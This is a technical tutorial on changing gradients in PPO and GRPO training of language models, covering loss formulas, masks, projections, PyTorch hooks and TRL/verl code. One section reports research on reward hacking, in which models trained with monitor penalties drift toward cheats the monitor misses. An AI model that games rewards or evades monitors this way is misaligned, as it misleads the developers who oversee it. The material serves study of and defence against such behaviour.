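# Implementing gradient masks, projections and auxiliary gradients in PPO and GRPO training of language models

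## How a reward becomes a weight change in PPO and GRPO training

In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of training, a language model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RL normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, treats that order as the standard recipe. Developers usually steer RL by changing the score, but they can instead alter the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and relative size of the next change. Gradient masks, gradient projections and auxiliary gradients all do this. They modify the same training loop, which uses one of two closely related algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

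### Sampling, scoring and the advantage

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. An inference engine (software built to generate text quickly, commonly vLLM or SGLang) holds a copy of the model and samples several responses to each prompt. A response is one complete output, also called a trajectory or rollout. The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 12-billion-parameter model for programming work, describes such a loop in full. Each step uses 256 prompts and samples 16 responses to each, for a total of 4,096 responses.

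Verifiers then give each response $o_i$ one number, its reward $R_i$. For Mellum 2, the verifiers included unit tests for code, a checker for mathematical answers and a language model judge.

A reward needs a baseline before it can guide learning, since 0.6 may be a fine result on a hard prompt and a poor one on an easy prompt. The advantage measures how much better a response did than its baseline. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses,

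$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and every token of response $i$ gets the same $\hat A_i$. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Later recipes often drop the division: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group mean and stops there, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.

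When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no policy gradient. *ExTra* (2026) proves this. The Mellum 2 trainer handles the problem by sampling about 1.5 times as many responses as it needs and discarding the groups whose rewards are all equal.

### Recomputed probabilities and the clipped loss

The responses now move to the trainer, a separate program (often built on PyTorch FSDP or Megatron) that can compute gradients. It runs the model over each response again and records the log-probability of every token. The inference engine has already computed these log-probabilities, but the trainer recomputes them because the two programs' values differ slightly even with identical weights. The programs use different numerical routines and add numbers in different orders.

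Mismatch between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities can make a run collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built an inference engine that matches its trainer bit for bit and compared it with vLLM in GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the matched engine, training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed log-probabilities, it fell to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps, and with vLLM's own log-probabilities, it fell to roughly 0.4. Trainers therefore add corrections. Mellum 2's trainer weights each token by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's and drops the token if that ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the best correction depends on where the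 mismatch comes from. Because training can collapse even when the gradient is not modified, a collapsed run is weak evidence against a modification unless an unmodified run with the same settings survives.

With the log-probabilities in hand, the trainer forms a loss, the quantity it will reduce. For token $t$ of response $i$ to prompt $q$, GRPO's loss is

$$\ell_{i,t}=-\min\!\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)+\beta D_{i,t},$$

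$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1 .$$

The original recipe averages this over the tokens of each response and then over responses.

The probability ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares the current policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that produced the batch. Trainers often take several optimizer steps on one batch, and the two policies differ after the first step. Clipping limits how far those steps can go. If a token's advantage is positive and its probability has already risen by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the objective uses the clipped term because it is smaller. That term does not depend on $\theta$, so the token's reward gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$.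 In every other case, clipping leaves the gradient unchanged. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule and tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, where $\varepsilon=0.2$ gave an average normalized score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit on the update. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect.

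The last term, $D_{i,t}$, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before RL. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Many newer recipes use little or no penalty. Mellum 2's coefficient was zero, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak or absent penalty can improve results in mathematics.

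### From the loss to new weights

The backward pass differentiates the loss with respect to every weight. For one token the result has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{i,t}=-c_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),\qquad c_{i,t}=k_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}\hat A_i+\beta\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\Big),$$

where $k_{i,t}$ is 0 for a token that clipping has silenced and 1 otherwise. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has one entry per weight and points in the direction that makes the token more likely. The coefficient $c_{i,t}$ is a single number, and the reward enters the calculation nowhere else. A reward can therefore lengthen, shorten or reverse each token's vector, but it cannot turn that vector toward different weights.

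GPU memory cannot hold thousands of long responses at once, so each GPU processes its share in microbatches and adds up the gradients. Mellum 2's microbatches each held two responses, or one when responses could run to 40,960 tokens. The GPUs then sum their results into one gradient $g$ for the whole batch. If the norm (length) of $g$ exceeds a limit, which was 1.0 for Mellum 2, the trainer scales $g$ down until its norm equals the limit. An optimizer, usually a version of Adam, then converts $g$ into a weight change. Adam rescales each entry of $g$ using a running record of past gradients, so the weight change is not proportional to $g$.

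Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the inference engine. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this transfer moves 140 gigabytes in each iteration. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *HybridFlow* that it takes up to 36.4% of the iteration's time when training and sampling run on different devices. Some systems let sampling continue while the trainer works, so responses come from slightly outdated weights. Mellum 2's trainer, for example, accepted tokens up to two steps old. Either way, later responses come from the updated model, so a change to the gradient also changes the data for later steps.

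### How PPO differs

PPO came first, and GRPO inherited its clipped loss. The main difference lies in the advantage. PPO trains a second network, the value model $V$ (or critic), to predict from a partial response how much reward is still to come. Each token then gets an advantage of its own through generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

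Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before token $t$, $r_t$ (with a single index) is the reward attached to token $t$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants between 0 and 1 that discount later terms. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much token $t$ raised or lowered the estimated total reward. With both constants at 1, the sum equals the total reward from token $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$. If the value model is accurate, a wrong step in the middle of a proof can receive a negative advantage while the sound steps before it do not.

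GRPO was designed to avoid PPO's value model. This model is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a score. A typical PPO system for language models uses four networks: policy, value model, reference model and reward model. PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from each token's reward, so the penalty reaches the weights through the advantage, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss. The value model also has its own loss, the squared error of its predictions. If it shares weights with the policy, those weights receive gradients from both losses, and the implementer has to specify which of them a mask or projection covers.

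### Masks, projections and auxiliary gradients

Write $g_i$ for the gradient that response $i$ contributes, so that $g=\sum_i g_i$, and $g'$ for the gradient after the intervention.

A **gradient mask** multiplies the gradient by chosen factors, usually zeros and ones, that can differ by weight and by response:

$$g'=\sum_i m_i\odot g_i ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. When the factors depend on the data, so that different responses update different weights, the technique is called gradient routing.

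A **gradient projection** removes the part of the gradient that lies outside a chosen set of directions:

$$g'=UU^{\top}g ,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the permitted directions.

An **auxiliary gradient** $h$ comes from a second objective, or from a second evaluation of the same one, and joins the policy gradient with some weight $\alpha$:

$$g'=g+\alpha h .$$

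In a model with two weights and $g=(3,4)$, a mask that blocks the second weight gives $(3,0)$. Projecting $g$ onto the direction in which both weights change equally gives $(3.5,\,3.5)$. Adding an auxiliary gradient of $(1,-2)$ with $\alpha=1$ gives $(4,2)$.

Ordinary trainers already use mild versions of gradient masks and auxiliary gradients. Clipping masks tokens, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* masks whole responses that have a negative advantage and whose probabilities have drifted too far since sampling. GRPO's KL term is an auxiliary gradient. All three adjust only the coefficient $c_{i,t}$, so a different choice of advantages could produce much the same update. A mask on weights can confine a response's whole effect to one part of the network, which no choice of rewards can do. Auxiliary gradients can also do more than adjust the coefficient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking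 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the policy gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights and uses the difference to favour regions where the reward changes gently.

### Why a reward penalty can backfire

The usual remedy for unwanted behaviour is a reward penalty. A monitor, which is a classifier or rule, flags suspect responses in the batch, and the trainer subtracts a penalty from the reward of each one. This changes which behaviour the training reinforces. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When the monitor affects the reward, its flaws can be exploited too.

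A toy task from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, makes the mechanism visible. The model answers simple questions and earns 1.0 for a correct answer, but a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for an intensifier such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor catches "actually" and misses "indeed". Suppose a group holds the four responses below and the penalty is 1.0. Subtracting the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives these advantages:

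| Response | Reward | Flagged | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | +0.175 | +0.675 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | +0.275 | −0.225 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | +0.275 | +0.775 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | yes | −0.725 | −1.225 |

The penalty suppresses "actually", but it also lowers the group mean, which raises the advantage of both unflagged answers. "Indeed" now has the highest advantage. Over many steps the model drifts toward the one intensifier the monitor cannot detect. Ward and colleagues observed this drift when they trained a small model with such penalties. In a coding task with an 8-billion-parameter model, a penalty eliminated the flagged cheat, but an unflagged one appeared in about 26% of responses, so a developer relying only on the monitor would have wrongly concluded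 that the model wasn't cheating.

With a gradient mask, the same flag determines only which weights the response may change, and the developer can later delete the weights that absorbed the flagged behaviour. The mask leaves the rewards unchanged, so "actually" and "indeed" still earn the same reward, and training does not favour the word the monitor misses. However, the model goes on cheating during training, and if it comes to do nothing else, no honest responses remain to reinforce. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail and did not measure how often that happens in practice, so their result shows only that the failure is possible.

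A second weakness of penalties is that they act only on behaviour someone thought to score. Mellum 2's RL data covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge, but had no safety category. During RL, the version that answers without extended reasoning improved from 43.1 to 66.3 on a tool-use test, while its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 8.4% to 23.1%. Projections and some auxiliary gradients are meant to limit such side effects by restricting how the weights can change, without requiring a separate reward for every behaviour worth preserving.

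## Where in the training step a gradient can be changed

Masks, projections and auxiliary gradients all replace $g$ with $g'$, and a trainer can make the replacement at several points in the training step. The choice of point matters because, between the loss and the new weights, the trainer sums contributions from thousands of tokens and responses, and the individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum. An operation that treats some tokens or responses differently from others therefore has to run before their contributions are summed.

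### From the loss to the new weights

The earliest place to change a gradient is in the loss, just before the backward pass. Every token still has its own entry in an array with one row per response, alongside its advantage, its log-probability and any flag from a monitor. The gradient hasn't been computed yet, so code here can only set the coefficient $c_{i,t}$, which applies equally to all weights. The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's open-source library TRL (*grpo_trainer.py*) contains several masks of this kind. One masks tokens about which the model was nearly certain, and another is the *DeepSeek-V3.2* mask on drifted responses. TRL applies these two masks before it adds the KL term, so a masked token still receives a KL gradient. It applies the mask for padding and tool output after adding the KL term, which removes both the policy loss and the KL term for those tokens.

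The next place is the computation graph. During the forward pass PyTorch records each operation, and the backward pass retraces the record to apply the chain rule. Calling `detach()` on a value keeps the value but cuts the record, so no gradient flows back through it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used this to build a mask in two lines:

```python
act = layer(x)
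x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is, so the model's output does not change. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by `mask`, so 0 blocks it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. Because the mask can differ by response, token and layer, a response can be used to train one layer and not another.

This code blocks more than the layer's own weights. A zero also stops the gradient that would have passed through the layer to earlier ones. In a transformer some gradient still gets around, because each layer's output is added to its input, but the result differs from the entry-by-entry mask $m_i\odot g_i$. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, an exact mask detaches the weights and not the output:

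$$y=m\,(Wx)+(1-m)\,(\operatorname{detach}(W)\,x).$$

The gradient with respect to $x$ is then unchanged, and only the gradient with respect to $W$ is multiplied by $m$. This requires a second matrix multiplication. A mask that blocks the same weights for every response doesn't need this method. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* recommends setting `requires_grad` to false on those weights, which leaves them out of the backward pass.

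During the backward pass, code can change gradients through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when it reaches a given tensor. A hook on an activation (a layer's intermediate output) receives a gradient with one row per response. It can apply the same masks as `detach()` and can also use the gradient's values, for example to cap each row's size.

A hook on a weight runs too late for that. If a linear layer computes $y_t=Wx_t$ for each token $t$, its weight gradient is

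$$\nabla_W=\sum_t \delta_t x_t^{\top},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient with respect to $y_t$ and the sum covers every token of every response in the microbatch. The GPU computes the whole sum as one matrix multiplication, so separate weight gradients for each response never exist in memory. The hook receives the finished sum. PyTorch then adds this sum to the weight's `.grad` field, which collects the contributions of successive microbatches.

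After the last microbatch's backward pass, `.grad` holds the gradient of the whole batch, and the contributions of individual responses can no longer be separated. On one GPU, this is the first point at which the complete gradient $g$ exists, so it suits operations that need all of $g$, such as a projection whose directions span several layers or a comparison between $g$ and an auxiliary gradient.

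Code inside the optimizer also has access to the moments, Adam's running averages from earlier batches. Some masks have to be implemented here. Ward and colleagues found that Adam would cancel their change to an adapter's overall gradient scale, so they gave their optimizer both the masked and unmasked gradients.

The optimizer step overwrites the old weights. If the code saved a copy, it can compute the change, but that change combines the effects of the current gradient, momentum and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), which are hard to separate at this point. Copying saved values back after the step guarantees that those weights stay fixed, regardless of what the optimizer did.

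### What has to happen before the sum

Let $T_i$ be the operation intended for response $i$. The trainer should end up with

$$g'=\sum_i T_i(g_i),$$

but after summation it has only $g=\sum_i g_i$. If every response gets the same linear operation $P$, the order makes no difference, because $\sum_i Pg_i=P\sum_i g_i$. A fixed projection is linear, as is a mask that treats all responses alike, so both can wait until after the sum.

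An operation that depends on the response must be applied before the gradients of different responses are combined. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a batch contains two responses, with gradients $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$. For a flagged response, the mask sets the gradient on parameter 1 to zero and doubles the gradient on parameter 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
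| No mask | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (4, 1) |
| Response 2 flagged | (1, 2) | (0, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Response 1 flagged | (0, 4) | (3, −1) | (3, 3) |

The unmasked sum is $(4,1)$ whichever response the monitor flags, but the correct result depends on which one is flagged. Code that receives only the sum must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Passing it the flags as well does not help, because different pairs of gradients can have the same sum. If the two gradients were $(4,1)$ and $(0,0)$ and response 2 were flagged, the sum would still be $(4,1)$, but the correct result would be $(4,1)$ instead of $(1,0)$.

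The trainer does not need a separate gradient for every response, though. It needs one sum for each treatment. With one mask for flagged responses and none for the others, two sums are enough:

$$g'=\sum_{\text{unflagged}}g_i+m\odot\sum_{\text{flagged}}g_i .$$

A simple way to get separate gradients for flagged and unflagged responses is to sort the batch so that no microbatch mixes the two. Each microbatch's weight gradient then needs only one treatment. The sorting has to come after the advantages are computed, because GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group. Ward and colleagues point out that, from then on, the batch loss is a sum of separate terms for each response, which makes routing possible.

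In pseudocode, with a data-dependent mask and a fixed projection in the same step:

```
compute advantages for the whole batch
sort responses into flagged and unflagged microbatches
total = 0
for each microbatch:
    loss = (sum of its responses' losses) / N    # N counts the whole batch
    grad = gradient of loss
    if the microbatch is flagged:
        grad = m * grad                          # before the sum
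    total = total + grad
total = U (U^T total)                            # after the sum
clip total, then take the optimizer step
```

The order in which a mask and a projection are applied can change the result. In the earlier example, a mask on the second weight turned $(3,4)$ into $(3,0)$. Projecting that onto the direction in which both weights change equally gives $(1.5,\,1.5)$, so the second weight moves despite the mask. The opposite order gives $(3.5,\,0)$, which keeps the second weight fixed but no longer lies along the permitted direction. If the projection acts separately on the masked and unmasked weights, both orders give the same result, and it satisfies both constraints.

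Conditional projections are the easiest to apply at the wrong point. Suppose a rule removes the part of a gradient along $d=(0,1)$ only when that part is negative. Applied to each response in the example, the rule leaves $(1,2)$ unchanged and turns $(3,-1)$ into $(3,0)$, for a total of $(4,2)$. Applied to the sum $(4,1)$, it changes nothing, because the part along $d$ is positive. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give different results, so a description has to state where the condition applies. Testing the condition on each microbatch is harder to defend, because the result then depends on how many responses fit on the GPU. Capping the gradient's norm on each microbatch has the same problem.

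### PyTorch hooks

PyTorch has a hook for most of these places. With `h` as an activation, `w` as a weight matrix and `bases` as a table of the permitted directions for each matrix, they look like this:

```python
# on an activation, one row per response
h.register_hook(lambda grad: grad * mask[:, None, None])

# on a weight, before the microbatch's gradient joins w.grad
w.register_hook(lambda grad: grad * w_mask)

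# on a weight, after it has joined w.grad
def after_accumulation(p):
    p.grad.mul_(w_mask)
w.register_post_accumulate_grad_hook(after_accumulation)

# on all weights, once per optimizer step
def before_step(optimizer, args, kwargs):
    for p, U in bases.items():
        p.grad.copy_(U @ (U.T @ p.grad))
optimizer.register_step_pre_hook(before_step)
```

These are alternatives, and they differ in how they return a result. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.register_hook*, a tensor hook should return a replacement gradient instead of modifying its argument. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.register_post_accumulate_grad_hook*, a post-accumulate hook receives the parameter and may edit its `.grad` in place. It works only on leaf tensors, which are tensors such as weights that no recorded operation produced. A pre-step hook also has to edit `.grad` to change the gradient, because PyTorch's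 *torch.optim.Optimizer.register_step_pre_hook* treats any return value as new arguments for the optimizer's `step` call. A matching post-step hook can act on the weights after the update.

Because norm clipping usually comes before the optimizer call, a pre-step hook receives a clipped gradient. An auxiliary gradient added there escapes the limit.

### Methods to override in TRL and verl

In TRL, the natural approach is to subclass `GRPOTrainer`. The sketch below assumes a model whose adapters apply a `detach()` mask in their forward pass when gradients are enabled.

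```python
class RoutedTrainer(GRPOTrainer):
    def _generate_and_score_completions(self, inputs):
        out = super()._generate_and_score_completions(inputs)
        out["flagged"] = monitor(out["completion_ids"])  # tensor, one entry per response
        return out

    def _compute_loss(self, model, inputs):
        set_mask(model, inputs["flagged"])
        return super()._compute_loss(model, inputs)

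    def training_step(self, model, inputs, num_items_in_batch):
        loss = super().training_step(model, inputs, num_items_in_batch)
        if self._step % self.current_gradient_accumulation_steps == 0:
            project_gradients(model)
        return loss
```

The first method attaches the flags. TRL then shuffles the responses and splits them into microbatches. The flags stay with their responses because both are stored in the same dictionary. Anything that depends on the response belongs in the second method, including changes to the advantages. TRL accepts either one advantage per response or one per token.

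The third method handles the summed gradient. The parent's `training_step` runs the backward pass before it returns, as discussed in the forum thread *Question about training_step Function in Class Trainer*. The `if` line, which TRL itself uses to time its steps, selects the last microbatch, when `.grad` is complete but the trainer has not yet clipped it. The `inputs` argument is not useful here because it still holds the prompts, not the sampled responses. Two of the three method names begin with an underscore, Python's convention for internal code, so a later version of TRL may rename them without notice.

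verl, an open-source library built on the HybridFlow design, divides the work differently. A controlling process hands out tasks, and workers on the GPUs hold the model. Each worker wraps an engine, and verl gives all engines the same methods, among them `forward_backward_batch`, which accumulates gradients, and `optimizer_step`. The engine can run on PyTorch's FSDP or on Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models. verl's *Engine Workers* names the Megatron class `MegatronEngineWithLMHead`, and a change to the summed gradient fits into a short subclass:

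```python
class ProjectedEngine(MegatronEngineWithLMHead):
    def optimizer_step(self):
        project_gradients(self)
        return super().optimizer_step()
```

`project_gradients` must read the gradients from where Megatron stores them, which is often not `.grad`. The developer registers the class under a new backend name and selects it in the configuration. Wu's *How to Extend verl* explains how to load such a class from outside the library with the `VERL_USE_EXTERNAL_MODULES` environment variable. An override of `forward_backward_batch` could run the flagged and unflagged responses separately.

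| Place | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Loss coefficients | `_compute_loss` | `register_policy_loss` or `set_loss_fn` |
| Computation graph, hooks | the model given to the trainer | the model built in `initialize` |
| Summed gradient | `training_step`, after the last microbatch | `optimizer_step`, before the parent's version |
| Optimizer | the `optimizers` argument | `initialize` |
| New weights | post-step hook | `optimizer_step`, after the parent's version |

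verl's two options for the loss are not equivalent. A function installed with `register_policy_loss` receives log-probabilities, advantages and a mask over tokens, but in verl's source its list of arguments has no room for a monitor's flag. A function passed to `set_loss_fn` receives the whole batch, which can carry one. The trainer hooks that Wu lists, such as `on_step_begin` and `on_step_end`, sound promising but belong to the controlling process, which does not hold the gradients. Many older patches modify `DataParallelPPOActor` or `MegatronPPOActor`, and verl has since removed both classes.

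In prime-rl, another trainer, the user supplies a function that computes the loss of a single response, as Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms* describes. This makes coefficients easy to set, but if the framework adds the losses together before the backward pass, the weights still receive one summed gradient rather than a separate gradient for each response.

### Common mistakes

The most common error is forgetting that hooks on weights run once per microbatch. Suppose a post-accumulate hook doubles `.grad`, and four microbatches contribute $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The hook doubles the running total each time, so the final gradient is $16a+8b+4c+2d$ instead of $2(a+b+c+d)$. An ordinary tensor hook gives the right answer because it receives only the newest contribution. Zero-one masks and fixed projections give the right answer with either hook, since applying them twice has the same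 effect as applying them once. Code tested only with these may therefore pass its tests and fail later, when someone changes a mask value from 0 to 0.5.

Scaling errors are harder to notice. Trainers scale down each microbatch's loss so that the accumulated gradient is an average. For its standard GRPO loss, TRL divides by the number of microbatches on each GPU before returning the loss. If a subclass then adds an auxiliary loss without the same division, that loss is eight times too strong in a run with eight microbatches. A threshold tuned on full gradients will also be wrong in a hook that receives gradients scaled down by a factor of eight.

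Sorting flagged responses into separate microbatches can also change the weight of their tokens in the loss. TRL's `bnpo` loss option divides by the number of tokens in the microbatch. If a flagged response of 100 tokens shares a microbatch with 900 other tokens, each of its tokens has a weight of 1/1,000, compared with 1/100 if the response has a microbatch to itself. The `dapo` option avoids this problem by dividing by the token count of the whole batch.

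Activation checkpointing saves memory by discarding intermediate results and rerunning parts of the forward pass during the backward pass. Code inside those parts runs twice, so a counter there will count double. A worse problem arises if the trainer switches a mask on for the forward pass and off once the loss is ready, because the second run then happens without the mask. Similarly, if the trainer disables an adapter for the forward pass and re-enables it before the backward pass, the backward pass differentiates a different model from the one that produced the loss. The TRL sketch avoids this by leaving the mask in place until the next microbatch replaces it. Pipelined training starts several microbatches before finishing the first, so each mask has to be passed along with its microbatch.

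Fused kernels, which merge several operations into one GPU program for speed, can cause a hook or method override to be skipped without an error. When a user turns on TRL's Liger option, the trainer calls `compute_liger_loss`, so an override of `_compute_loss` never runs. The fused code also reads the final layer's weights directly, without calling the layer, so a hook on the layer doesn't run either, although a hook on the weight tensor still works. Megatron's `gradient_accumulation_fusion` option writes weight gradients straight into a separate buffer, `main_grad`, so a hook on a weight may receive a placeholder instead of the gradient.

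Developers often compute auxiliary gradients with `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns a gradient without accumulating it in `.grad`. Post-accumulate hooks therefore do not run during that call, but tensor hooks on the weights do. A mask implemented as a tensor hook will also apply to the auxiliary gradient, even if it was meant only for the policy gradient.

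## Dividing the gradient among tokens and responses

Code that edits the loss can change only one number per token, yet most published variants of GRPO do nothing more. Without the KL term, the gradient of a batch is

$$g=-\sum_i\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}\,k_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}\,\hat A_{i,t}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}).$$

The advantage $\hat A_{i,t}$, the probability ratio $r_{i,t}$ and the clipping switch $k_{i,t}$ come from GRPO's loss, though here the advantage may differ from token to token. The normalization weight $w_{i,t}$ comes from averaging over tokens and responses, and $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. The token's coefficient is the product of these five factors. The gradient is linear in the coefficients, so halving a coefficient halves that token's contribution, and setting it to zero masks the token.

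*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni et al., 2026) rewrites ten GRPO-style methods in nearly this form. The methods differ only in the weight, the ratio and the regularization term. One of them, CPPO, is GRPO with the weight set to zero for every response with a small advantage.

### Averaging over responses or over tokens

Suppose a batch holds one response of 100 tokens and one of 900. The original GRPO averages the token losses within each response, then averages the results over the two responses. A variant called DAPO averages over all 1,000 tokens. Another, Dr. GRPO, divides the sum of the token losses by a constant, here the two responses times a maximum length of 2,000, or 4,000.

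| Averaging | Weight per token, short response | Weight per token, long response | Total weight, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | 1/200 | 1/1800 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 1/1000 | 1/1000 | 1/10 and 9/10 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1/4000 | 1/4000 | 1/40 and 9/40 |

Per-response averaging penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so it encourages longer wrong answers. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, averaging over all tokens, as DAPO does, reduces this length bias, and dividing by a constant removes it. TRL uses the DAPO version by default.

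The choice also affects tokens that several responses share. Responses to the same prompt often open identically, and they have the same vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ at each position in that opening. The advantages of a group sum to zero, so with equal weights the contributions to an opening shared by the whole group cancel. Fontana and colleagues point out that they don't fully cancel when the weights depend on response length. If the 100-token response is correct, with an advantage of +0.5, and the 900-token response is wrong, with −0.5, each token of the shared opening gets a coefficient of 0.5/200 − 0.5/1800, or about +0.0022, which strengthens the opening. If the long response is the correct one, the coefficient is about −0.0022, and training weakens the same opening.

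A token mask can change all these weights if the code recounts the remaining tokens. Suppose a mask removes 800 tokens from the long response, leaving 100 tokens in each response.

| Averaging | Before the mask | After, recounted | After, fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response, short response | 1/200 | 1/200 | 1/200 |
| Per response, long response | 1/1800 | 1/200 | 1/1800 |
| Over all tokens, both responses | 1/1000 | 1/200 | 1/1000 |

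With per-response averaging, recounting multiplies the weight of each surviving token in the long response by nine. With token averaging, it multiplies the weight of every token in the batch by five, including those in the response with no masked tokens. Adam largely cancels a factor that stays constant over the whole run, but not a change in the balance between responses. Recounting makes sense for tool output, which the policy did not write. A mask that should remove some tokens' influence without changing the weight of the others needs a fixed denominator.

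Counting tokens separately on each GPU causes the same problem as counting them per microbatch. If the two responses are on different GPUs, the weights return to 1/200 and 1/1800. The DAPO loss in Swift, another open-source trainer, therefore counts tokens across all processes, according to Swift's *Loss Types* documentation.

These errors may not show up in the loss curve. With per-response averaging and one step per batch, the policy loss is zero before every step because all ratios are 1 and the advantages sum to zero. Fontana and colleagues advise against using the loss to monitor progress.

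### Credit for individual tokens

A few steps usually decide whether an answer is right, so several methods replace GRPO's uniform credit.

PPO's value model does so through generalized advantage estimation. Suppose a model writes a wrong proof in three steps, and treat each step as a single token. The value model puts the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step, 0.7 after it and 0.2 after a mistake in the second. The final reward is 0. With $\gamma=1$, the advantages are:

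| Step | Change in predicted reward | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sound | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2, mistaken | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 3, builds on the mistake | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With $\lambda=0$, the sound step is credited, but every error in the value model directly affects the gradient. With $\lambda=1$, the value model serves only as a baseline, and the sound step is penalized for the failure along with the other steps. The effect of intermediate values depends heavily on response length. At $\lambda=0.95$, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so in a long response the final reward affects early tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions.

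A process reward model (PRM) judges each reasoning step directly. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use one only for prompts on which every sampled response fails, since these give GRPO no policy gradient. Such prompts are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on every response for 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and after one epoch of GRPO the figure was still 39.9%. If the PRM gives step $k$ of response $i$ the score $s_{i,k}$, every token in step $j$ gets the advantage

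$$\hat A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)},\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j}s_{i,k},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all steps of all responses to the prompt. A step thus earns credit for the steps it leads to.

Because $c_{i,j}$ sums the scores of the remaining steps, it cannot rise as a response goes on if the scores are probabilities. Early steps therefore tend to get positive advantages and late steps negative ones, whatever their quality. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every $c_{i,j}$ leaves the advantages unchanged, which blocks one way of fooling the PRM. But a phrasing that adds 0.1 to every step's score raises $c_{i,j}$ by 0.1 for each remaining step, so it raises $c_{i,j}$ more for early steps than for late ones and changes the advantages.

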